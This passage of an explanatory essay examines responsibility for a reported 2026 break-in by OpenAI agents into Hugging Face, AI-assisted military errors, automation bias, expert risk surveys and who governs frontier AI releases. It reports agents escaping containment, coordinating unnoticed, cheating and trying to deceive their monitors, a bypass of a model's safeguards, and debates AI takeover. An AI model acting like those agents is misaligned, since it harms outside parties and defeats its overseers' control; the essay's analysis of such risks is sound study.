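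Pitt could accept all of this and still say that the machine had no values. But the agents raise a difficulty that guns and tomato harvesters do not, because no human selected the target. Even if a model has no values, we can still say that its training made it likely to do things that no user would have chosen, so a technology that is neutral in Pitt's sense may still be unpredictable or unsafe.

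### Who is responsible

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap*. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control its behaviour. A machine that learns changes its own behaviour, so its makers may be unable to predict or control it. It seems unfair to blame the makers and senseless to blame the machine, which leaves nobody to hold responsible.

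The break-in partly fits this description. Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company did not know it was happening. Criminal law may have such a gap because hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly, as cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins points out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*

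But OpenAI did control when the agents ran, what they could connect to and who was watching. If a company can't predict what a system will do, that is a reason to take more care with it. The law has long treated dangerous animals this way. Someone who keeps a tiger has to pay for the injuries it causes, even if its behavior was unpredictable.

California took this approach on 16 November 2026, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls this a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the community. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.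 In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office adds that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments.

The case depends partly on whether OpenAI could have seen the harm coming. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The warnings that Newport cites and the observations in May support this. But one of the three outside investigators titled a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Both can be true, because courts usually ask whether people could have foreseen that general kind of harm, not every detail of it. OpenAI could have expected an agent to get out without expecting 700 of them to cooperate.

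OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. This is a weak defence. In an American case from 1932, two tugboats without working radios had missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable, because a whole industry can be careless. And if every major company knows that its agents misbehave, any of them will find it harder to call the next incident unforeseeable. Still, OpenAI's answer suggests that replacing its managers would not be enough to fix the problem.

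*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Bonta as saying at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." Yet he says in his complaint that OpenAI's models ignore instructions, cheat, try to deceive their monitors and attack other companies. The two statements are consistent because Bonta holds people responsible for building and running dangerous machines. His case would be much weaker if the machines were harmless.

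Even when people are responsible, the blame can fall on the wrong ones. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers, even if that human had little control over what happened. After the Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable and charged the backup driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver was at fault, but Uber had designed a system that relied on one bored person to stay alert for hours.

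At OpenAI, the equivalent would be to blame whoever restarted the tests in July. Those staff may not have known what another team had seen in May, and they did not set the company's pace or decide how it trained its models. Blaming people is therefore only part of an answer, since blaming a junior employee can protect a company just as effectively as blaming a rogue machine.

### What would prevent the next one

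Whoever is most to blame for a harm may not be the one who can best remedy it. Hugging Face did nothing to deserve the intrusion, but it limited the damage by detecting it, and it can prevent other attacks by repairing its own weaknesses. Test designers could let agents report that a task is impossible and give them credit when they are right.

OpenAI's plans deal with both the people and the models. It is isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring the agents' reasoning. It is also setting stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's development, and says it will slow the growth of capabilities when its safeguards need time to catch up. In the invented example above, care alone cut the risk to 2%, while care combined with better-behaved agents cut it to 0.1%, which suggests a good reason for doing both.

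Khlaaf's remedy, basic engineering, is probably the quickest way to prevent a repeat of this particular accident. A company can easily disconnect a hacking test from the internet. But customers want agents that can send messages, buy things and change software on other people's computers, and agents can't do that without outside access. The safety of these agents depends more on what they do with that access.

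Improved containment may also become less effective as agents become more skilled. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt security controls alone will prevent similar incidents. The two sides can test their disagreement by comparing careful and careless companies. If only the careless ones keep having break-ins, Khlaaf and Newport will have identified the main problem. If agents keep getting out of companies that took every precaution critics now recommend, carelessness will no longer explain the failures.

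## Which danger is larger: recorded harm and expert estimates

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did little damage. In a far deadlier case from 2026, the US military bombed a school while using AI to help choose its targets, and nobody involved thinks an AI had escaped control. Judged by recorded harm alone, people and their mistakes look like the larger danger, but records cover only what has already happened. To compare this danger with a future loss of control, we also need estimates, which have their own weaknesses.

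### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. The mission blamed a US airstrike and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. Other counts are higher. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

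President Trump told reporters on 7 March, without giving evidence, that the attack was "done by Iran". According to ProPublica, the research group Bellingcat said the next day that it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. On 11 March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) said that American military investigators had preliminarily concluded that the United States was responsible. In July, the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had still not directly accepted blame, and by 23 October the Pentagon had not published its findings. We therefore have good evidence about who fired the missiles, but most of what we know about AI's part comes from unnamed sources.

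The military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images with other intelligence, suggests targets and helps plan strikes. Maven draws on language models, including Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

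The trouble began because American intelligence still classified the building as a naval facility after it had become a school. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, the note went unseen because the military's computer systems were not connected. Three sources told CNN that the targeting software contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that people, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck it.

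Accounts differ on what AI contributed to this error. In March 2026, Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed the analysts. The compound had probably been on a target list the US had built over decades. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school appeared in public business listings, but the analysts either missed these signs or failed to update the database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search might have found the school.

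People involved in the Pentagon's internal review later gave Bloomberg an account in which the software mattered more. According to EconoTimes's summary, Maven recommended the site as a target on the first day because military records still labelled it a Revolutionary Guard facility, and some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had also cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) mentions only the software, but the review it describes reportedly also cites old intelligence and reduced staffing. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made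 the final decision.

Both accounts could be largely right. People failed to correct the record, and Maven passed on their error as a recommendation. Since the compound was probably an established target, the military might have bombed it even without Maven. But a slower process might have given someone time to notice the school. Either way, this looks like negligence rather than misalignment. Former officials interviewed for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) said that the AI systems largely did what people had programmed them to do, and that the people may have been unable to keep up.

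Keeping up is partly a matter of staffing. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Suppose a proper human check takes ten minutes (an invented figure). Checking 5,000 targets then takes

5,000 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 833 hours

or about 104 people working eight-hour shifts, compared with 21 people for 1,000 targets. An army that speeds up its software without adding reviewers has chosen to check each target less carefully, even if it never describes the decision that way.

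After the strike, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and began using AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software is good at comparing thousands of old records with new images, but this would help only if people acted on what it found, and CNN's sources say people ignored the alerts they already had.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

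During the same war, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Armed Americans were getting ready to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found that it was wrong. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

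Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. This second step may have done as much harm as the first, because it put an unchecked answer in a format that commanders were used to trusting.

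One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". That is one person's judgement, and China might have only protested if the ship had been boarded. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. But a fight between two nuclear powers could have killed far more people than the strike on Minab, even though it would have begun with an ordinary chatbot error that somebody failed to check.

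Competition with China may have contributed. According to CNN, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), American officials say the country must not fall behind China in military AI, and in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to its use. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* adds that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. If haste to keep ahead of China helped the false report get through, a policy meant to prepare for war with China made that war more likely.

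### Automation bias

Commanders and analysts can show *automation bias*, psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It also affects people who are good at their jobs.

In 2023 the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, X-rays used to look for breast cancer, and placed each in one of several standard categories according to how suspicious it looked. For each image they saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but the researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. The table gives the average share of images that radiologists put in the right category.

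| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Great | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the images right when the suggestion was wrong. The study was small, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the radiologists may have been less careful than usual. But the task was familiar, and they did not have to rush through thousands of targets.

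The result matters for any system that relies on a person to approve what an AI recommends. Suppose two such systems each have a human reviewer, and the AI in each makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes lets 10 through, while one who catches only 20%, like the least experienced radiologists, lets 40 through.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested the same tendency in a military setting, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. The participants were members of the public, so the figures may not apply to soldiers, but the pattern suggests that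 a short introduction to AI could make overconfidence worse.

Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school that found people relying on a language model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender".

Deferring to a machine makes sense if it is more accurate than the person. According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times quotes, Maven recognised objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures suggest that a machine's faster answer may be less accurate than an analyst's, though the software has changed since then, and the problem in Minab was an outdated record, not a failure to recognise a building.

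### Petrov's decision

People can also overrule a machine that is wrong. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a command centre for early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and relations between the two countries were terrible. Petrov told his superiors that the computer's report was a false alarm.

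He doubted the warning because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He was right, though he later said he had been far from certain. The satellite system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flare of missile engines.

Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors might also have recognised the false alarm, so we cannot know that he prevented a war. But if he had reported the attack as real, his report would have reached leaders who had only minutes to decide, and they would have had less reason to doubt a warning that the officer on duty believed.

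Human judgement can fail just as badly when the machine is right. In July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members told the captain it was descending towards them.

Putting a human in charge is therefore only a partial safeguard. Petrov had a separate source of information, understood the system's weaknesses, and knew what a real attack should look like. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship checked where the claim had come from. Even a conscientious reviewer would have been much less likely to find the error with 86 seconds for each target and no access to the 2019 note about the school.

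### What the incident databases count

Three or four famous cases are too few to show which kind of harm is most common. The best-known wider record is the AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers and editors build mostly from news reports. There were 233 new incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than the year before, according to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index.

People cause many of these incidents deliberately. They use AI to make fake videos of politicians and sexual images of real people, and to clone voices so they can trick relatives into sending money. Many other incidents are closer to negligence, such as self-driving car crashes and arrests of innocent people after a faulty face match. Far fewer recorded incidents involve an AI system pursuing a goal against its owner's wishes, and before 2026 few of these caused serious damage outside a test.

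More specialised collections give a different impression. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a list of court cases in which somebody submitted material that AI had invented, such as quotations from judgments that do not exist. It has more than a thousand entries, nearly all of which involve people who failed to check a chatbot's work. In a study from March 2026, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched posts on X for cases of AI systems deceiving users or ignoring their instructions. It found nearly 700 over about six months, most of which did little harm, and the monthly number rose roughly fivefold. Whether a reader worried more about human negligence or about the systems would therefore depend on which collection they read.

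The way people collect incidents affects the totals in several other respects:

- News editors prefer stories with a victim and a villain, so a fraud is more likely to enter a database than a hiring program that quietly rejects good applicants for years.
- Armies and companies keep many failures secret. CNN's report on the Chinese ship appeared months after the event and depended on people willing to talk.
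- Much of what AI agents do happens inside the companies that build them. The public learned about the message boards at OpenAI only after the attack on Hugging Face.
- Volunteers mostly read English, and they have more time to search in some months than in others.

A count also gives every incident the same weight. The strike on Minab is one entry, and so is a fake video that a few thousand people watched. If a database held 99 fake videos and one school bombing, 99% of its incidents would be deliberate misuse, but negligence would have caused nearly all the deaths.

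The growth in entries is hard to interpret as well. If ten times as many people use AI and incidents double, each use has become safer on average, but the total harm may still have grown. The databases do not record the billions of uses in which nothing went wrong, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. They are good evidence that people already use AI to do harm and are often careless with it, but they don't reliably measure how much harm each cause does.

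### Why the record says little about a catastrophe

We could learn little from even a perfect record about an event that has never happened. In August 1975 a typhoon destroyed the Banqiao dam in China and dozens of smaller ones, and the floods killed at least 26,000 people. Someone ranking the dangers of dams in July 1975 by earlier deaths in the region would have missed the most important one.

There is a simple way to see how little a short record proves. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe from AI is p each year and never changes. The chance of getting through four years without one is (1 − p)⁴. About four years have passed since the launch of ChatGPT. Statisticians often reject a value of p only if it would make what we observed less than 5% likely. The highest value we could not reject is the one for which

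(1 − p)⁴ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.53

By this standard, four quiet years are therefore compatible with a yearly risk as high as 53%. Hardly anyone thinks the risk was that high, but people who think it was low must base their view on something other than those four years, such as what the models could do. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1% in the same way would take about 300 quiet years.

Assuming that p stays the same also makes the record look more informative than it is. Models from 2023 could not break into another company's servers, so the lack of a disaster from them is almost no evidence about models that can. The record also could never show human extinction, because nobody would be left to look at it.

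This reasoning gives no grounds for thinking AI is a greater danger than people. No terrorist has used AI to start a pandemic and no leader has used it to seize permanent power, so the record is an equally poor guide to the worst kinds of misuse. The record is still useful because a catastrophe of either kind would probably involve several failures, some of which investigators can already see. The Minab strike showed that warnings in a computer system can go unread, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents can coordinate without their owner noticing. Neither incident gives us the probability of a disaster, but both identify failed safeguards that people can test again.

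### What experts estimate

Without a useful record, researchers have turned to expert opinion. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published one of the few surveys that split existential risk from AI by cause. They wrote to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. Respondents were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios was responsible. The scenarios were a single superintelligent system taking over; many systems gradually gaining influence and then escaping control; a world that, without any sudden takeover, increasingly pursued goals that were easy to measure instead of what people valued; a war that AI had made worse; and deliberate misuse.

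The median estimate for each scenario was roughly 10 to 15%, and respondents also gave considerable weight to possibilities that the survey had not listed. Individual estimates varied widely, and most respondents said they had little confidence in their own answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The survey offers only limited evidence about which danger is larger. Two of the five scenarios clearly involve AI systems that people cannot control, and two involve people fighting or doing harm on purpose. The fifth, about measurable goals, could count as misalignment or as structural risk, and that choice determines which side comes out ahead. The survey also left out how likely any catastrophe was, and all the respondents had chosen to work on risks from AI.

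Later surveys have reached far more people but mostly asked different questions. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. Some were asked for the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. Others were asked for the chance that this would happen *because people could not control advanced AI systems*, and their median answer was 10%.

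Those answers cannot both be right, because every catastrophe of the narrower kind is also one of the broader kind. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the event easier to imagine. Depending on how the researchers worded the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If a few extra words can double the median, a gap of a few percentage points between misuse and loss of control is very weak evidence about which danger is larger.

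Respondents to the same survey also rated how much concern various dangers deserved over the next thirty years, and they rated the human dangers highest. Among them, 86% thought that the spread of false information, for example through fake videos, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 73% both for dangerous groups using AI to make weapons such as engineered viruses and for authoritarian rulers using it to control their people. These results are consistent with the 10% estimate, because a danger can deserve great concern for being likely even if it is not the worst.

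Experts also disagree more than a median suggests. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among specialists in AI risk and 0.38% among forecasters who had been unusually accurate on earlier questions about world events. After months of exchanging arguments, the two groups had hardly moved closer together. Good forecasters may be better at avoiding exaggeration, but their track records come from questions that resolved within a year or two, and nobody knows whether they are as accurate about events decades away.

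A 2025 survey suggests where some of the disagreement comes from. Severin Field questioned 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two groups, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. While 78% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, a central idea in the case for worrying about losing control of AI. An expert who hasn't heard of the idea may have good reasons to doubt the danger, but their low estimate is weaker evidence than one from an expert who has considered the idea and disagrees with it.

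All these surveys came before the incidents of 2026. They show that serious people hold very different views and that neither danger is a fringe concern, but they do not establish which danger is larger.

### A takeover by people or by AI

Even if both dangers were equally likely, one might be worse. Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote the study of AI-enabled coups, compared them in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, rough notes he published in January 2025. He asks which would treat everyone else better after taking over the world, a person using AI or an AI acting for itself.

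Davidson thinks a typical human-level AI might live up to human moral standards better than a person picked at random. He points out that existing models are more patient, honest and unselfish than most people. Evolution often rewarded our ancestors for cruelty and selfishness, and people still often gain from behaving badly. But developers can choose what they reward an AI for, and they can watch its behaviour far more closely than any parent watches a child.

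The strongest objection is that an AI that has taken over the world is atypical. If developers tried to train it to be honest and accept correction, the takeover shows that they failed, and its earlier politeness may have been a pretence. Its values could be unlike anything humans have ever cared about. Davidson agrees that this makes the AI's case considerably worse.

Someone who overthrows a government and betrays his allies is likely to be more ruthless and vain than the average citizen. But even a cruel dictator usually loves somebody, enjoys some of what other people enjoy, and needs subjects to rule. Most tyrants in history have left most of their people alive. An AI with strange goals and enough robots would not need people in the same way.

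The objection therefore seems stronger if we are worried about extinction than if we are worried about permanent oppression, which a person might want for its own sake but an indifferent AI would have no reason to impose. Davidson claims only that a human takeover *might* be worse, and the argument supports no more than that. But the argument does undermine the common assumption that a catastrophe is less serious if a human ends up in charge.

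### Where the next effort does most good

A government or a charity that has to decide what to work on does not need to know which danger is larger. It needs to know how much its next piece of work would reduce each one. Suppose that misuse carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and loss of control carries 3%. The next unit of effort, perhaps a year's work by a good research team, would cut the risk from misuse by a tenth or the risk from loss of control by a third. All of these numbers are invented. The gains are

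misuse: 5% × 1/10 = 0.5 percentage points

loss of control: 3% × 1/3 = 1 percentage point

The team should work on loss of control, although it is the smaller risk, because the same effort achieves twice as much.

That answer can change as the work goes on. If each unit of work cuts the risk from loss of control by the same proportion, a second unit would lower it from 2% to about 1.3%, or 0.7 points. A third would lower it by only about 0.4 points, less than the 0.5 available from working on misuse, so the next team should switch to misuse.

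The numbers could also favour tackling misuse from the start. If a cheap measure, such as screening orders for the DNA of dangerous viruses, halved the risk from misuse, that risk would fall by 2.5 points, a larger reduction than halving the risk from loss of control would achieve. If one catastrophe would be much worse than the other, each reduction has to be weighted by the severity of the catastrophe it makes less likely.

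Nobody has reliable figures for how much a year of work reduces either risk, and that reduction may be even harder to estimate than the risks themselves. Some measures avoid this problem because they help with both. A company that keeps its most powerful model secure makes it harder for a criminal to steal the model and for the model to copy itself to a computer outside the company's control.

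## Who makes the decisions about AI

Better security or another month of testing reduces the danger only if someone with the power to order it does so. The case of Claude Fable 5 illustrates who has that power. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, and both the company and the US government made important decisions about it within a month.

### From plan to use

Anthropic's managers decided to build the model. Their board could have stopped them, but they needed no permission from anyone outside the company. The public usually learns about a new model when the company announces it, and the company discloses only some of the details. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models from 2025, and the developers of 80 of them did not release the training code. For several of their largest models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer reveal how much data they used or how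 long the training took. Fudan University notes that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 to 40.

AI companies depend on others for computing power. Investors have to fund it, Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Any of these could slow a developer down. So could a local council that refused to let it build a data centre, and the council is the only one of them that residents elect.

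Anthropic also chose how to test Fable 5 and how cautious to be. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled its staff working on safeguards against hacking in the month before release, and set its filters to block many harmless requests along with the dangerous ones. US government experts had been testing its models for nearly two years, but the agreements were voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that earlier agreements of this kind did not provide for informing the public about the tests or include every frontier company. The law firm Pillsbury notes that states such as California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. California's law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not let the state block a release.

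The company then decided to let anyone use Fable 5. It limited Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who would use it to defend software.

Military use of AI depends on contracts, and refusing the government's terms may be expensive for a company. Anthropic's contract language barred the government from using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, recounts that when Anthropic would not loosen this language in February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American firm, and Anthropic went to court. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI signed a contract for classified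 work a day after the government acted against Anthropic. Congress could decide by law whether AI may help with surveillance or choose whom to kill, but in this case a company and a government department were deciding it between themselves.

| Decision | Who makes it | What outsiders can see | Who else can delay or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to build | Company managers and board | Little before the announcement | Investors, by withholding money |
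| How much computing power to buy | Managers, with investors and suppliers | Large deals and building projects | Chip makers, export officials, local councils |
| Which tests to run | The company | Whatever summary it publishes | In the US, hardly anyone; in the EU, the European Commission can run its own tests |
| Whether to release | The company and, since June 2026, in practice the US administration | The announcement, but not the administration's criteria | Regulators in the EU and China, for their own markets |
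| Whom to sell to | The company | Its published terms | The US Commerce Department |
| Whether to allow military use | The company and the military | Terms that one side or the press reveals | Congress and the courts |

### How few companies there are

Companies produced 87 of Stanford's 95 notable models, or 91.6%, and universities produced one on their own. Three companies account for a large share of the list, with 19 models from OpenAI, 12 from Google and 11 from Alibaba:

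(19 + 12 + 11) ÷ 95 ≈ 44%

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI development, choose these models by hand, so the list does not include every model. It also counts a small specialised model the same as the world's most powerful one. Anthropic had only seven entries, fewer than Alibaba, yet the Center for American Progress names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the three American companies with a clear lead. The 44% figure therefore probably understates the concentration among the most powerful models.

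Only a few companies develop frontier AI in the United States, which gives a handful of executives a great deal of power. It also makes the companies easier to regulate, because a government would have few of them to inspect.

### Who can remove the people in charge

OpenAI began as a charity and is still controlled by one, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns about a quarter of the company, according to The Fletcher School, and it alone can appoint and remove the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release. But Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported in 2025 that the foundation and the company had almost the same people on their boards, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank chief executives to its boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds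 two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

A board may also have less power in practice than it has by law. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

Anthropic has a different arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees own no shares in the company and can choose a majority of the directors, who can replace the chief executive. The trustees choose their own successors. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

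Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose management can replace its head. Anyone can buy Alphabet shares, but its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each and together cast just over half of all votes. Suppose that founders own 10% of a company in ten-vote shares, and everyone else's shares carry one vote. The founders' share of the vote is

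(10 × 10) ÷ (10 × 10 + 90 × 1) ≈ 53%

so they win even if every other shareholder votes against them.

The public came closest to influencing any of these arrangements in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to restructure. State attorneys general supervise charities, so the company needed the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. They obtained 20 concessions. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not profit, when making decisions about safety and security. This influence was real, but it depended on OpenAI's history as a charity, and Anthropic and Google have never needed such approval.

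### The order of June 2026

Within hours of returning to office in January 2025, Trump cancelled President Biden's order requiring frontier AI companies to share safety test results with the government. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. By May, Loesel (2026) was describing plans for a similar and arguably more intrusive policy.

Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. Under this order, the director of the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, uses secret tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. The order states that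 it does not authorise a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to join.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and in one case the model had written code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

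The government had not published the letter or its reasons. In Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, a lawyer called the letter's breadth unprecedented. The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Export controls normally cover goods and technology that leave the country, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department had none.

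Anthropic tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same flaws, so it considered the bypass minor. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

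OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 model to everyone. At the government's request, it instead launched the model on 26 June with a small group of partners, whose names it gave to the government. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The R Street Institute and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, both concluded that the United States now had in practice the licensing system that Trump's order had ruled out.

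I think this conclusion needs one qualification.

OpenAI could legally have refused, but nobody knows what would have happened if it had. It had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market, so its consent is weak evidence of what it wanted.

A government may well need an emergency power of this kind, as the Center accepts, but nobody outside the administration could check how it used the power. Another article in Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any compulsory permit that lacked a basis in law. That protection works only if somebody sues in time. One of Anthropic's customers, a firm with employees in Canada, did sue, but the government lifted the controls after 18 days, and few lawsuits end that quickly.

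### A framework nobody can read

The administration finished the voluntary framework by the start of August but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still secret. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for it under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group sued on 1 September to enforce the request. The group wanted to know what was in the framework, which companies were taking part and what law allowed it.

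The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to release the key documents. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), officials found 30 records totaling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework itself, and withheld every page. They cited exemptions for classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and internal discussions.

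Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the hacking tests could help developers train their models to pass them. The reason for hiding who the trusted partners are and what law the government relies on is less clear. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that gives the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under the present rules it could happen without voters finding out.

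### Europe and China

The European Union has legal powers that the American administration had to improvise. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. Companies do not need approval to release a model, and they can challenge the Commission in court. An elected parliament passed the law and anyone can read it, but the law cannot stop an American company from building a model or using it in the United States.

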